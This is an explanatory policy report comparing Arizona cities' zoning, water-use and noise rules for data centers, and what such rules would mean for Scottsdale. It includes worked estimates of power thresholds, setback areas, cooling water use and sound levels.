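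Scottsdale's land use table already has a row for data processing and hosting. If the council added a "data center" row with stricter terms and left the old row alone, a developer could apply under the old one. To prevent this, a text amendment would need to revise the old row as well as add the new one.

### Data centers that serve another business on the site

Cities usually exempt a data center that is accessory, or ancillary, to another use, such as a server room in a hospital, bank or town hall, because few people want a public hearing about each one.

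Chandler's exemption applies only if the data center takes up no more than 10 percent of the building's footprint, serves the property owner's own operations and not outside customers, and is not in a separate building.

Phoenix planners borrowed the 10 percent figure but described it in two ways. The summary in the City of Phoenix's *Staff Report Zoning Ordinance Text Amendment Z-TA-2-25-Y* (2025) applies it to the building's footprint, while the attached draft code applies it to the gross floor area of all buildings on the site. For a four-story office with 25,000 square feet on each floor, the allowance would be 2,500 square feet under the summary and 10,000 under the draft code. The draft code's allowance could be much larger on a campus with several buildings. The draft code also omits the summary's ban on separate buildings, so a company could have put its whole allowance in a separate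 building.

Staff in Gilbert, a suburb southeast of Phoenix, proposed a stricter rule that would require a special use permit for any data center, even an ancillary one, according to the town. Developers couldn't avoid the permit by calling a large data center "ancillary" to a small office, but ordinary employers would also need permits for their server rooms.

Oro Valley removed standalone data centers but kept ancillary uses legal. Anna Clark, who chairs the town's planning commission, had warned that companies may need more capacity than a server closet provides and could go elsewhere to get it, De Leon reported. In Scottsdale, the two data centers near the airport would not qualify as ancillary under Chandler's test, because each takes up far more than a tenth of its building.

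### Setting a size threshold

The Scottsdale direction concerned "large-scale" data centers, so a rule that followed it would need a numerical threshold. Of the five cities in the table, only Tucson included one in its adopted rule. The City of Tucson's *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers*, the text that went to its council, covers any data center that exceeds either 25,000 square feet of gross floor area or 20 MW of demand.

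Tucson lowered its draft limits to those figures. Goodyear's *Data Center Regulation Comparisons* (2026) records an earlier Tucson draft with limits of 50,000 square feet and 50 MW. A City of Tucson fact sheet, *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026), had the lower figures by May 28, 2026.

The fact sheet counted several buildings as one data center only if they were on a contiguous site and had the same controlling owner. The August text dropped the ownership requirement, so a developer can no longer avoid the threshold by putting neighboring buildings in the names of unrelated companies. Two buildings on separate sites would still count separately.

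Oro Valley's staff proposed banning data centers that need 20 MW or more, counting the combined power of connected buildings and parcels. A staff member told the planning commission that staff had chosen the threshold "purely by judgment" and that it matched Tucson's, De Leon reported. Commissioner William Thomas thought 10 MW would suit the town better.

A power limit also needs a method of measurement. Tucson's text refers to what a data center "uses," but a new building may take years to fill with computers and use far less than its full capacity at first. Scottsdale could avoid this problem by basing the limit on the most power the building's electrical equipment can deliver, or the most the utility has agreed to supply.

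### Two data centers under two rules

At 150 watts per square foot, a rough figure for an ordinary data center, a 10 MW building similar to the data centers at Scottsdale's airport would have about 67,000 square feet, and a 200 MW campus would have about 1.3 million.

| | 10 MW building | 200 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Tucson floor-area test (over 25,000 sq ft) | Over | Over |
| Tucson power test (over 20 MW) | Under | Over |
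| Result under Tucson's rule | Council must rezone | Council must rezone |
| Result under Oro Valley's rejected scheme | Conditional use permit | Banned unless the council rezones to a PAD |
| Result under Oro Valley's adopted rule | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Oro Valley's rejected scheme and Tucson's rules both use a 20 MW threshold, but they classify the small 10 MW building differently. Under Oro Valley's scheme, it would have been a modest project that needed a permit. In Tucson, it is a "large-scale data center" because of its floor area, even though it uses half the power limit. To avoid that classification, it would have to fit within 25,000 square feet, which would mean using at least 400 watts per square foot.

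Most data centers would reach Tucson's floor-area threshold of 25,000 square feet before they reached 20 MW. A building of exactly that size uses less than 4 MW at 150 watts per square foot and 7.5 MW at 300 watts. It would need 800 watts per square foot to reach 20 MW. For most buildings, Tucson's real threshold is therefore somewhere around 4 to 8 MW, and describing the rule as applying to data centers above 20 MW is misleading.

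The power test covers small buildings that use a lot of electricity. A 24,000-square-foot hall packed with AI chips could draw 25 MW, and a rule based only on floor area would miss it. An operator can also increase a building's demand without adding space by replacing old servers with denser ones. Floor area is easier to check from plans, but power is more closely related to residents' concerns because it determines how much heat the cooling equipment must remove and how much backup generation the site needs.

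If Scottsdale copied Tucson's thresholds, even a 5 MW data center would probably count as large-scale, because it would have about 33,000 square feet at the ordinary density of 150 watts per square foot. To cover only bigger projects, Scottsdale could keep the 20 MW threshold and raise the floor-area threshold to about 130,000 square feet, roughly the size of a 20 MW data center at that density.

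Although Oro Valley's rejected scheme included a "ban" and Tucson's rule does not, under either one the developer of the 200 MW campus could ask for a special district and the council could refuse.

### Which districts to allow

Phoenix allows data centers with a special permit in two commercial districts, its commerce parks and two industrial districts. Mesa limits them to general and heavy industrial land, and only where the council has approved a PAD that specifically authorizes a data center. Tempe's proposal covered general industrial, heavy industrial and mixed-use educational districts, according to the city.

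A rule that only confined data centers to industrial districts would change very little in Scottsdale, because the city's land use table already appears to do that. The council would have to close one of the two industrial districts to data centers, or change the approval they need in those districts, to gain new control.

Leaders in Peoria, northwest of Phoenix, agreed in September 2026 to update the city's roughly 20-year-old zoning provisions on data centers, Santa Cruz reported in *Metro Phoenix city to tighten data center rules after 20 years*. Goodyear's comparison had listed Peoria that June as a city without a standalone data center ordinance. Both descriptions can be accurate if the old provisions are part of Peoria's general zoning code.

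Unlike Scottsdale, Peoria had a pending data center project. Aligned Data Centers was moving ahead with a two-building campus there in May, and the city had no other data centers in its pipeline, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *Aligned Data Centers moves ahead with two-building campus in Peoria* (2026).

### How far from homes

Required distances vary more than any other part of these rules. Mesa requires 400 feet from residential property, though a PAD can adjust that. Tempe requires 500 feet. Oro Valley's rejected proposal would have required 250 feet from residential areas and 500 feet from parks and schools, the same distances the town uses for drive-throughs. Tucson requires 2,640 feet (half a mile) from homes, schools and most residential zones.

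The land affected grows with the square of the distance. If a single house is treated as a point on a map, each rule closes a circle of land around it:

| Distance | City | Land closed around one house |
|---|---|---|
| 250 feet | Oro Valley (rejected) | 4.5 acres |
| 400 feet | Mesa | 11.5 acres |
| 500 feet | Tempe | 18 acres |
| 2,640 feet | Tucson | 503 acres |

If the 47-acre General Dynamics property in Scottsdale were square, Mesa's required distance from homes would mean about 110 acres without a home, including the site. Tucson's would mean about 900 acres, or 1.4 square miles. Tucson also requires 1,000 feet from commercial and office zones. Scottsdale is so built up that it might have no industrial parcel that meets both of Tucson's distances, in which case the rule would effectively ban data centers. City staff would have to map the parcels to find out.

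Where the measurement starts also matters. Tucson measures from the data center's site, so a developer cannot comply by moving noisy equipment to the far side of the property. The Phoenix draft required mechanical equipment, such as transformers and generators, to be 150 feet from streets and residentially zoned land. That rule leaves more land available and gives the developer a reason to lay out the site with neighbors in mind. Phoenix also wanted data centers at least half a mile from high-capacity transit stations, which would matter little in Scottsdale because the city has no light rail.

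Large distance requirements protect some neighborhoods better than others. Vivek Bharathan of the No Desert Data Center Coalition told Tucson's council that the areas its rules left open to data centers were mostly south of the city, where low-income and Latino residents live, AZ Luminaria reported. Other speakers said even half a mile was too close.

Tucson also limits the buildings to 50 feet in height and 40 percent of the lot, and the owner must normally keep the rest as natural open space permanently. The data center that Chandler rejected in 2025 would have been 85 feet tall, according to a City of Chandler planning agenda (2025).

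Tucson's coverage limit would leave about 19 acres of a 47-acre site for construction. If an eight-acre substation counted toward that total, two-story buildings on the remainder would have about 940,000 square feet of floor space, enough for roughly 140 MW at the ordinary density. Height and coverage limits alone would therefore shrink a project on that site but still allow one many times larger than any data center in Scottsdale today.

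### Who gets to say no

The smallest change that would end by-right approval on Scottsdale's industrial land would be to replace the "P" in the data processing row with "CU," which would require developers to get a conditional use permit. Phoenix's special permit is similar. The council decides whether to grant it after the planning commission makes a recommendation.

Phoenix presents its permit as a way to manage growth. Planning director Josh Bednarek said the city was "not banning data centers" and that the process would bring developers to city staff earlier, according to the City of Phoenix.

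A rezoning requirement gives the council more freedom than a permit requirement. Officials generally judge a permit application against criteria in the code, but a council can refuse a rezoning because it prefers another use for the land. Chandler's council had that freedom in 2025, when it sided with its planning staff, who had recommended denial, over its planning commission.

Tucson requires a rezoning and a long public process for large data centers. The developer must hold a neighborhood meeting and go through a public hearing. A zoning examiner then reviews the request, and the mayor and council decide, according to the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). The developer must also notify property owners within half a mile and neighborhood associations within two miles. The council adopted the rules 6-1, and they took effect on September 4, 2026.

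Councilman Kevin Dahl was comfortable voting for the rules because "we have discretion." He also guaranteed that the current members would reject any hyperscale project, according to AZ Luminaria. For developers, that promise has nearly the same practical effect as a ban while those members remain in office. After an election, a new council could approve a project without changing the code.

Mesa's experience shows a risk in copying another city's text. Mesa had used PADs to adjust matters such as setbacks and building form, but its code did not explicitly let the council use one to add a land use. The 2025 ordinance had to create that power before making data centers depend on it. Gilbert's staff, by contrast, proposed barring any change to the data center standards through a PAD, so that developers could not negotiate exemptions.

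New rules also may not cover projects already under way. Mesa let developers with complete applications continue under the old code. Malone Méndez reported that the EdgeCore complex approved in March 2026 was exempt from the 2025 rules, although the company had cut its plan from 2.1 million square feet to 1.2 million.

### Oro Valley, the closest parallel

Before October 2026, Oro Valley was in much the same position as Scottsdale. Nobody had asked to build a hyperscale data center in Oro Valley, but the town's code would have allowed one by right.

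Oro Valley's staff still took the possibility seriously because of a project in Phoenix, where Menlo Digital has approval for a 38-acre campus in the Ahwatukee area and says it can supply more than 250 MW. De Leon reported that staff pointed out the town had vacant land and redevelopment sites of that size.

EdgeCore's and Baker's plans elsewhere suggest that 200 MW would be hard to fit on Scottsdale's 47-acre General Dynamics site. At Menlo's density, it would hold about 310 MW. Menlo's figure is a developer's own, and a utility would still have to deliver the power, but it makes the shortage of very large sites a less reliable protection than city staff suggested.

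Oro Valley Mayor Joseph Winfield and Vice Mayor Melanie Barrett raised the subject about three weeks before the vote, and the council adopted the ban in a 10-minute special session without discussing the motion. Winfield called the ban the first of two steps, with a fuller study to follow. Barrett's motion left future councils free to adopt a conditional use permit or another process after looking at power, water, noise and the benefit to residents, according to De Leon.

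Scottsdale is so far giving its attorney time to compare models before it changes its rules, but the by-right rule remains in force in the meantime. Oro Valley acted before finishing its analysis, adopting a broad rule that its own mayor said needed more study. Tucson and Marana took longer, each spending about a year on its rules. Marana finished in December 2024, before it had received a project application, according to the town's *Town Clarifies Data Center Review Process and Development Standards*.

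Scottsdale's situation differs from Oro Valley's in three ways. Oro Valley's old code allowed data centers in commercial zones as well as its tech parks, while Scottsdale's appears to confine them to industrial land. Scottsdale already has two data centers, so it would have to decide how a ban on standalone ones applied to them. Part of the case for Oro Valley's ban was financial, with Council member-elect Rosa Dailey arguing that the town would gain little because it has no property tax. Scottsdale has one, so a large data center there could bring in more revenue.

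The ban also went further than the planning commission wanted. Clark called an outright ban "a very, very bad idea," and Thomas thought existing employers in the Tucson area would need more data processing and storage. Commissioner Sandra Wilson, who cast the only vote against the permit scheme, saw no reason to allow any standalone data centers. Scottsdale's council could well split the same way if it gets as far as a draft.

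### Do strict rules drive out investment?

When Phoenix published its draft data center rules in 2025, Jordan Rose, a lawyer whose firm represents several data center developers, warned that they would "regulate new data centers out of existence" in the city, Murphy reported. Murphy counted 12 data center projects in Phoenix, from early designs to finished buildings, with an estimated construction value of $6.32 billion. Supporters of the industry also said it creates secondary jobs and helps advanced manufacturing.

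The complaints also concerned the details of Phoenix's draft. Only four of the city's 15 village planning committees, which advise the city, approved it as written, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Phoenix Planning Committee Villages Oppose Rush to Data Center Killing Ordinance*. Critics there found parts of the text ambiguous, worried about investments already made, and feared that a required letter from the electric utility would amount to a moratorium. Rose's own firm publishes the Reporter, and the headline may reflect a bias against the ordinance, but the objections were specific enough for the city to answer.

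Phoenix addressed some of them. Staff met three times with land use attorneys, builders, data center operators and utilities, then revised the proposal, according to the City of Phoenix's *GPA-2-25-Y Backup Memo* (2025). AZBEX's *Phoenix council votes for data center restrictions* reported that the adopted version exempted projects the city had already approved and gave the noise rule specific limits. Rose then praised the result, saying Phoenix had "found a way to balance stakeholder issues" (quoted by Ramos, in *Phoenix adopts data center regulations*).

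That reversal weakens the broadest form of the objection. Once the details were workable, an industry lawyer accepted a rule that required a permit, restricted which districts allow data centers and set distance requirements. The rules' later effect on investment is harder to judge because some of the large projects that have gone ahead, such as EdgeCore's in Mesa, were exempt.

Marana's 2024 ordinance requires data center developers to go through a full rezoning, with hearings before the planning commission and the council, according to Holland & Hart's *Data Centers in the Desert* (2026). The town still approved a 600-acre rezoning in January 2026, which its council wanted. In Tucson, by contrast, developers have good reason to stay away because Dahl has promised to refuse every hyperscale project. Tucson's proposed rules fell one vote short of a formal recommendation because two planning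 commissioners feared that they over-regulated the industry, AZBEX reported.

Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego and other supporters of that city's rules replied that the investment brings few permanent jobs. In Oro Valley, Winfield cited the town's limited remaining employment land, and Dailey said data centers would take commercial and tech park sites that could otherwise produce jobs and sales tax.

The available numbers support the cities' view that data centers create few jobs for their size. The developer in Chandler expected 50 to 80 workers in a data center of about 423,000 square feet, or one for every 5,300 to 8,500 square feet. Mesa's parking standard also suggests low staffing. It requires one space per 5,000 square feet for the first 200,000 and one per 10,000 after that, so a 1.2 million-square-foot data center needs only 140 spaces, while an ordinary office that size would hold thousands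 of people.

The argument about land depends on whether anyone else wants the site. On a remote parcel with no other buyers, 80 jobs may be better than none. The sales to Banner Health and ASM in north Scottsdale suggest that a data center on a comparable site would displace another employer. The council would have less reason to refuse a data center in an industrial building that has stood empty for years, and a conditional use permit would let it treat the two sites differently.

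## Water rules for data centers and other large users

Two data centers of the same size can use very different amounts of water, depending on their cooling systems. A city can regulate this directly through its zoning code. It can also use a large water user ordinance, which covers all heavy users, including bottling plants and resorts.

### How cooling uses water

An evaporative cooling system pumps warm water from the building to a cooling tower, where fans blow air through it. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest of the cooled water returns to the building. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates and regularly drain some of what remains, because minerals build up in it.

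Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. Cooling each kilowatt-hour of computing therefore evaporates about 0.4 gallons, and total use is nearly half a gallon once the drained water is included. The method works well in a desert, where evaporation can cool water into the 70s on a dry 110-degree afternoon using little electricity beyond what the fans and pumps need.

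Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid between the computers and equipment that releases the heat. If that equipment is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, the system uses almost no water after the first filling. But a closed loop can also pass its heat to a cooling tower, which evaporates as much water as it would without the closed loop.

In July, Mayor Lisa Borowsky described a system that recycles its water, but her description could fit more than one kind. An ordinance that required only "closed-loop cooling" might allow a building with cooling towers on the roof. Scottsdale could avoid that by limiting the gallons used per kilowatt-hour or by restricting the source of the water. Tucson's staff took the second approach in a draft that would have banned cooling data centers with drinking water, according to the City of Tucson's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

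Saving water usually takes more electricity. A dry cooler cannot bring the coolant below the outdoor temperature, so on hot days many data centers also have to run compressors, as an air conditioner does. The increase is smaller for newer AI servers that tolerate warm coolant.

### The water use of a 200 MW data center

The basic formula is:

**Annual water use = average computing power × hours in a year × water used per kilowatt-hour**

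A 200 MW data center uses some of its capacity for cooling and holds some in reserve. If its computers draw an average of 150 MW, they use about 1.31 billion kilowatt-hours a year (150,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours).

The amount of water used per kilowatt-hour matters more than the exact load. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that U.S. data centers used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023. That is about a tenth of a gallon per kilowatt-hour, or slightly more counting only the computers' electricity. The average includes many buildings that evaporate little or no water, so a data center in Arizona cooled entirely by evaporation would use several times as much per kilowatt-hour.

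For comparison, Scottsdale would deliver about 60 million gallons of water a day, or 22 billion a year, assuming roughly 250 gallons a day per resident, including water for businesses, resorts and irrigation.

| Cooling at a 200 MW data center | Gallons per kWh | Gallons a year | Gallons a day | Share of Scottsdale's estimated deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully evaporative | 0.475 | 625 million | 1.7 million | 2.8% |
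| U.S. average | 0.1 | 131 million | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | Near zero | 440,000 | 1,200 | Under 0.01% |

The last row assumes 80 employees who each use 15 gallons a day. If the computers ran at a constant 200 MW, the figures in the first two rows would be a third higher.

Even at the highest estimate, a data center would not exhaust Scottsdale's supply, but 2.8 percent is a lot for one customer, about as much as 6,800 residents use at the same 250 gallons a day. A data center with evaporative cooling also uses the most water in summer, when residents are watering their yards, so the annual share understates the strain on pipes and treatment plants in July.

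Dry cooling shifts some water use to power plants because it takes more electricity. Berkeley Lab's estimate of the water used to generate data centers' electricity comes to about 1.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour. If dry cooling raised the 200 MW center's electricity use by 10 percent of its computing load, generating the extra power would take about 158 million gallons a year, a quarter of the 625 million saved on site. Most of that water need not be Scottsdale's drinking water. Palo Verde, the nuclear plant west of Phoenix, uses treated wastewater for cooling.

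### Scottsdale's water supply and the Colorado River decision

Scottsdale gets water from the Colorado River, the Salt and Verde rivers, wells and treated wastewater. The Colorado is the biggest source, and its water arrives through the Central Arizona Project (CAP) canal. *Colorado River Shortage*, an older City of Scottsdale page, put the river's share at about 70 percent in 2024.

The Colorado River was in a declared shortage in 2026, though the first level of shortage did not reduce Scottsdale's municipal supply. In August, Lake Mead, the reservoir that largely determines deliveries, stood at about 1,039 feet above sea level, a level the city called historically low. The shortage had not led to mandatory limits on water use in Scottsdale, according to the City of Scottsdale's *Colorado River Update*. The rules that had governed the river since 2007 were due to expire at the end of the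 year.

The federal ruling that Councilman Adam Kwasman wanted to wait for in July was probably the replacement for those rules. The federal government released its 10-year plan on July 31, according to Watershed Management Group's *Urgent Revisions Needed for the Large Quantity Water Users Ordinance*, and the Interior Department announced the size of the cuts in August.

Arizona, California and Nevada will together lose 1.25 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year for two years. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet of that, or about 30 percent of its supply from the river, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona faces 30% Colorado River water cut in new federal plan*. *Colorado River cuts won't make Phoenix taps go dry* (Hager, 2026) puts the cut at 27 percent, which is more precise because the state's full entitlement is 2.8 million acre-feet. The cuts begin on January 1, 2027, according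 to NPR's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up* (2026).

Scottsdale warned residents not to apply the statewide percentage to their city. The city normally uses only part of its Colorado River allocation and has stored some of the rest underground. Its losses also depend on which supplies the government cuts and how much other Central Arizona Project customers use, according to the City of Scottsdale's *Scottsdale evaluating impact of new Colorado River rules*.

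By October, Scottsdale faced a 17 percent cut to its Colorado River water, though residents would not feel the effect right away, according to ABC15's *Scottsdale faces a 17% cut to its Colorado River water supply* (2026). If the city used its whole allocation and still got 70 percent of its water from the river, the cut would remove about 12 percent of its total supply, or roughly 7 million gallons a day. The actual loss should be smaller because Scottsdale leaves some of its allocation unused. A 200 MW data center cooled entirely by evaporation would add demand equal to about a quarter of that 7 million gallons.

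KNPR (2026) reported that federal officials will revisit the river rules every two years and that deliveries to the three downstream states could fall by up to 40 percent. A data center approved under one set of cuts could still be operating after several more.

New water is also likely to cost more than the water cities already have. Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego told KNPR that the city would have to look for additional supplies that might be less cost-effective. The best argument for making large users bring their own supply is that Scottsdale could otherwise buy expensive water for one large new customer and spread the cost across everyone's bills.

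Scottsdale's 2026–27 budget left out $48.2 million for a project to improve Bartlett Dam and $67.7 million for equipment to purify recycled water, according to Graber's *Scottsdale City Council axes water projects*. The city council passed the budget 7-0. Two weeks later, however, its agenda included spending $8.25 million on long-term water storage credits, according to Govly's *City Council* (2026). These credits give the holder a right to pump water that someone has already stored underground.

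Scottsdale could still require data centers to use recycled water if the purification money were left out. Cooling towers can use treated wastewater that is not clean enough to drink, and the city already has some. Whether the requirement would be practical depends on how much of that water is uncommitted and whether pipes reach the industrial land where a data center could go.

The council may have taken up water rules again in September. On September 23, *Phoenix adds water storage, Scottsdale weighs new rules* (Klepp, 2026) reported that cities in the Phoenix area were looking at ways to manage future water demand. The timing fits the September meeting the city manager had suggested for Borowsky's large water user request but does not prove that the council discussed her proposal.

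### How Phoenix's large water user ordinance works

Borowsky had cited Phoenix's ordinance as an example. Phoenix adopted it in 2024, and it applies to customers expected to use at least 250,000 gallons a day. The Phoenix City Code requires a new customer at that level to apply for service and submit a water conservation plan. An existing customer must do the same if it wants larger or additional meters and is already above the threshold, or if the new meters would let it reach the threshold.

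The plan must include ways to use less water, waste less or use recycled water. Owners of undeveloped land must apply for water service when they apply for any development approval. The city can therefore examine a project's water use before construction starts, even if zoning allows the building by right.

The water director decides whether to provide service. A customer that would use less than 500,000 gallons a day qualifies if the director finds that it will use water as efficiently as practicable and that the use fits the city's water plan.

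The director can also refuse service to a customer that would use 500,000 gallons a day or more if the city lacks the water or the project brings too little economic benefit. The customer must agree to offset at least 30 percent of its use with recycled water, unless the director sets a different percentage. For the fully evaporative 200 MW data center, 30 percent would be about 510,000 gallons a day, which would leave 1.2 million gallons a day for the city to supply.

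The code lets a customer count as "recycled" the water it saves or reuses elsewhere in Phoenix's service area, provided the saving would not have happened otherwise. A data center could presumably pay to replace grass at a park or fix another customer's leaks. That may save more water per dollar than laying a new pipe, but the city has to verify that the savings are real and permanent.

For customers using 500,000 gallons a day or more, Phoenix requires the director to consider whether the applicant will transfer rights to a water supply that fully offsets its use. An applicant could decline and still get service. The supply would also have to meet the state's assured water supply rules, which cover a 100-year period. Fully offsetting the evaporative data center's use would take about 1,900 acre-feet a year.

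Once connected, a large user must update its conservation plan every five years. It cannot use more than 120 percent of its approved amount in any year, and the city can suspend service if it does. A customer approved for 490,000 gallons a day would therefore avoid the stricter tests that apply at 500,000 and could still use up to 588,000 without breaking the annual limit.

Tucson's mayor and council must approve a large water user's conservation plan, under which at least 30 percent of the water must come from reclaimed sources, according to the City of Tucson. Violations can lead to fines and suspension of service.

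That difference could matter in Scottsdale, where the zoning code appears to allow data centers by right on industrial land. An ordinance like Phoenix's would give a city official some control over a water-intensive project there, while one like Tucson's would give the council a vote, but only on water. Neither would do much about a dry-cooled campus, which could still be noisy and use a lot of power.

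A city has reason to use both landscaping rebates and water rules for large users. Rebates target existing demand, while Phoenix's ordinance mostly deals with demand that has not arrived yet. *City of Phoenix and Large Commercial Water Users* (Wilson, 2026) reports that outdoor use at single-family homes accounts for 27 percent of Phoenix's water demand, while commercial, industrial and institutional customers together account for 23 percent. Rebates might therefore save more water than rules for a few large customers.

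### What a 250,000-gallon threshold would cover

In July, Borowsky gave a figure of 250,000 gallons a year, but she almost certainly meant "per day." She had just named Phoenix, whose threshold is 250,000 gallons a day, calculated as an annual average.

The daily version is 365 times larger, at about 91 million gallons a year. That is nearly the same as Tucson's original threshold, which the Arizona Daily Star said would supply about 1,100 Tucson homes. The yearly version works out to 685 gallons a day, enough for about three homes.

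| Customer | Approximate gallons a day | 250,000 gallons a year | 250,000 gallons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW data center, evaporative | 128,000 | Covered | Not covered |
| 200 MW data center, dry coolers | 1,200 | Covered | Not covered |
| 200 MW data center, U.S. average | 360,000 | Covered | Covered |
| 200 MW data center, evaporative | 1.7 million | Covered | Covered, including the 500,000-gallon tests |

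The data center rows use the same rates as before and assume that computing averages three-quarters of capacity. A fully evaporative data center would then reach Phoenix's threshold at about 30 MW, and one with the U.S. average rate would reach it at about 140 MW. The two small data centers near Scottsdale's airport would fall below the daily threshold even if they relied entirely on evaporation.

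A yearly threshold would cover a dry-cooled data center because of its sinks and toilets. It would also cover many restaurants, apartment buildings, car washes and schools, and the city would have to review conservation plans from all of them.

Phoenix had about 20 customers above the daily threshold while it was considering its ordinance, including resorts, hospitals, bottling plants and government entities. Fronteras Desk's *Large water users in Phoenix could face new requirements* reported that the city proposed to exempt these existing customers from some conservation requirements and focus on new users. Scottsdale has about a seventh of Phoenix's population, which suggests it has roughly three such customers, or more if its resorts and golf courses use a lot of city water.

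In Tucson, a lower threshold would extend the rules for large water users to ordinary businesses. About 15 customers, mostly golf courses, used more than the original threshold of 7.48 million gallons a month. Lowering it to 1.87 million would add about 56 more, according to Watershed Management Group figures reported by De Leon (2026) in *Tucson council takes up large-water-user rules Tuesday*. The group wanted the lower threshold, and it wanted large users to offset every gallon they could not reuse with two gallons saved or supplied elsewhere.

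Tucson's council made a much smaller change on September 22. It voted 4-3 to lower the threshold for large water users to 8,500 hundred cubic feet a month, or about 6.4 million gallons, and ordered tougher rules within 120 days (De Leon, 2026, *Tucson council lowers water-use trigger for big users in 4-3 vote*). The new threshold is still about 209,000 gallons a day. Casanova (2026) reported in *Tucson City Council tightens large water user rules slightly* that residents had asked for significant changes, but the council approved only the minor ones staff proposed.

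A water-use threshold near Phoenix's would exempt most existing Scottsdale businesses but still cover a large data center that uses evaporative cooling. To cover smaller data centers too, the council could set a cooling standard in the zoning code, which would not affect restaurants or golf courses.

### The advice about Axon

Borowsky proposed a general rule partly because of Axon, which plans a headquarters in Scottsdale. She said the city attorney had advised that Scottsdale could not require the company to bring its own water, but she did not explain the legal reasoning. City Attorney Luis Santaella was at the meeting, but during that item he spoke only to give the dates of the council's August meetings, according to the City of Scottsdale transcript.

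An ordinance might change the answer, depending on the reason for the advice. The problem may have been that Scottsdale had no written rule to support such a demand and would have been singling out one company. If so, a general ordinance would help by setting a written standard for every customer of the same size.

The attorney may instead have concluded that state law, or an earlier commitment to Axon, prevented the city from demanding water. A city ordinance cannot override state law, and applying a new rule to a project with existing commitments could itself prompt a lawsuit. Borowsky told the city's lobbyist that a far-reaching water rule would probably need to involve the state.

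Phoenix's ordinance only partly supports the rule she wanted. It shows that another Arizona city has adopted a general standard and considers whether an applicant will bring water, but Phoenix does not require every large user to bring it. Scottsdale would be closer to existing practice if it required a conservation plan and gave credit for a new supply.

A Phoenix-style ordinance might not have applied to Axon. At 15 gallons per worker per day, an office would need more than 16,000 workers to reach 250,000 gallons a day. Housing, a hotel or extensive landscaping on the same site could bring the total closer, but only if the ordinance counted them as part of one facility. Phoenix combines neighboring sites when they are under common ownership or control and serve the same or closely related purposes. Under that rule, Scottsdale would need to decide whether a company's offices and the apartments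 next door count as one facility.

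## Noise limits and electricity requirements

Dry coolers save water but need more fans and electricity, so a strict water rule for data centers can increase noise and power demand. Members of Scottsdale's council have named both as concerns. The city can set noise limits itself but has much less say over electricity, because utilities and their regulators decide how power is supplied and what it costs.

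### Where the noise comes from and how cities measure it

Most of a data center's everyday noise comes from cooling. Fans on the roof or in an equipment yard make a steady rush of air, and the compressors in chillers add a lower hum. Transformers hum too. This equipment runs through the night, when there is less traffic to mask the noise. Backup generators, usually large diesel engines, are louder but run only for tests and power failures.

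Sound levels are measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two identical fans running together are 3 decibels louder than one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, puts noise around data centers at up to 92 decibels. A federal workplace guideline calls for hearing protection at 85 decibels over eight hours. The 92-decibel reading was presumably taken close to the equipment, so it is a poor guide to the noise in a bedroom several streets away.

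Most limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. C-weighted decibels (dBC) discount it much less. A transformer hum at 65 decibels reads about 65 dBC but only about 48 dBA. The Daily Herald reported that neighbors of a data center in Aurora, Illinois, complained about constant low-frequency noise as well as the decibel level. An operator there could meet a dBA limit while neighbors still hear a hum indoors.

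A limit of 55 decibels also means little unless the rule specifies whether inspectors measure the sound beside the fans or at a neighbor's fence, and at what hour. Traffic may drown out a sound at noon that could be the loudest on the street at 3 a.m.

### How sound falls with distance

For a single small source in the open, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles:

**Level at the new distance = level at the first distance − 20 × log₁₀(new distance ÷ first distance)**

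Suppose a group of chillers produces 75 dBA at 50 feet. The formula gives these levels farther away:

| Distance | Level | Where that distance or level appears in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 250 feet | 61 dBA | Oro Valley's rejected distance from homes |
| 400 feet | 57 dBA | Mesa's and Marana's distance |
| 500 feet | 55 dBA | Tempe's distance; Phoenix's daytime limit |
| 890 feet | 50 dBA | Marana's new night limit |
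| 1,580 feet | 45 dBA | Phoenix's night limit |
| 2,640 feet | 41 dBA | Tucson's distance |

Noise has to travel more than three times as far to drop to 45 dBA as it does to drop to 55 dBA. On a square 47-acre site, the size of Scottsdale's General Dynamics property, chillers in the center would be about 715 feet from the edge and produce 52 dBA there. That would meet a 55 dBA daytime limit at a house next door but exceed either city's night limit, so the developer would have to buy quieter equipment or put up barriers.

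The formula leaves out several factors. Ten identical chillers are 10 decibels louder than one, and close to a long row of fans, the sound fades by only about 3 decibels each time the distance doubles. Walls and soft ground reduce noise, while cool, still air near the ground at night can carry it farther. Frederick County (2024), in Maryland, warned that sound can travel up to 2.5 miles from its source, though at that distance it may be far below any legal limit.

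Acoustic engineers use detailed models to predict noise. *Preliminary Sound Impact Assessment*, a study for a project beside an existing power plant, combined manufacturers' data with an international standard for outdoor sound and predicted 45 dBA at the nearest home. That prediction covers normal operations and assumes low-noise equipment, so a city that relies on a study like this needs to measure the noise once the machines are running.

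### Phoenix's limits

Phoenix's first draft, in May 2025, would have barred a data center within 300 feet of a residential district from exceeding the existing noise level at its site by more than 5 percent, according to the City of Phoenix. Percentages work badly with decibels because a noisier neighborhood would have had to accept a bigger increase, 3 decibels at an existing level of 60 compared with 2.5 at 50. If the 5 percent referred to sound energy instead, the allowance would have been about 0.2 decibels, too small to enforce.

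The rules the council adopted that July limit data center noise to 55 dBA between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. and 45 dBA between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., measured at the property line of the nearest residentially zoned property, according to the City of Phoenix's *Staff Report Z-29-A-14-1* (2025). The council can also attach a project-specific noise standard to a special permit, AZBEX reported.

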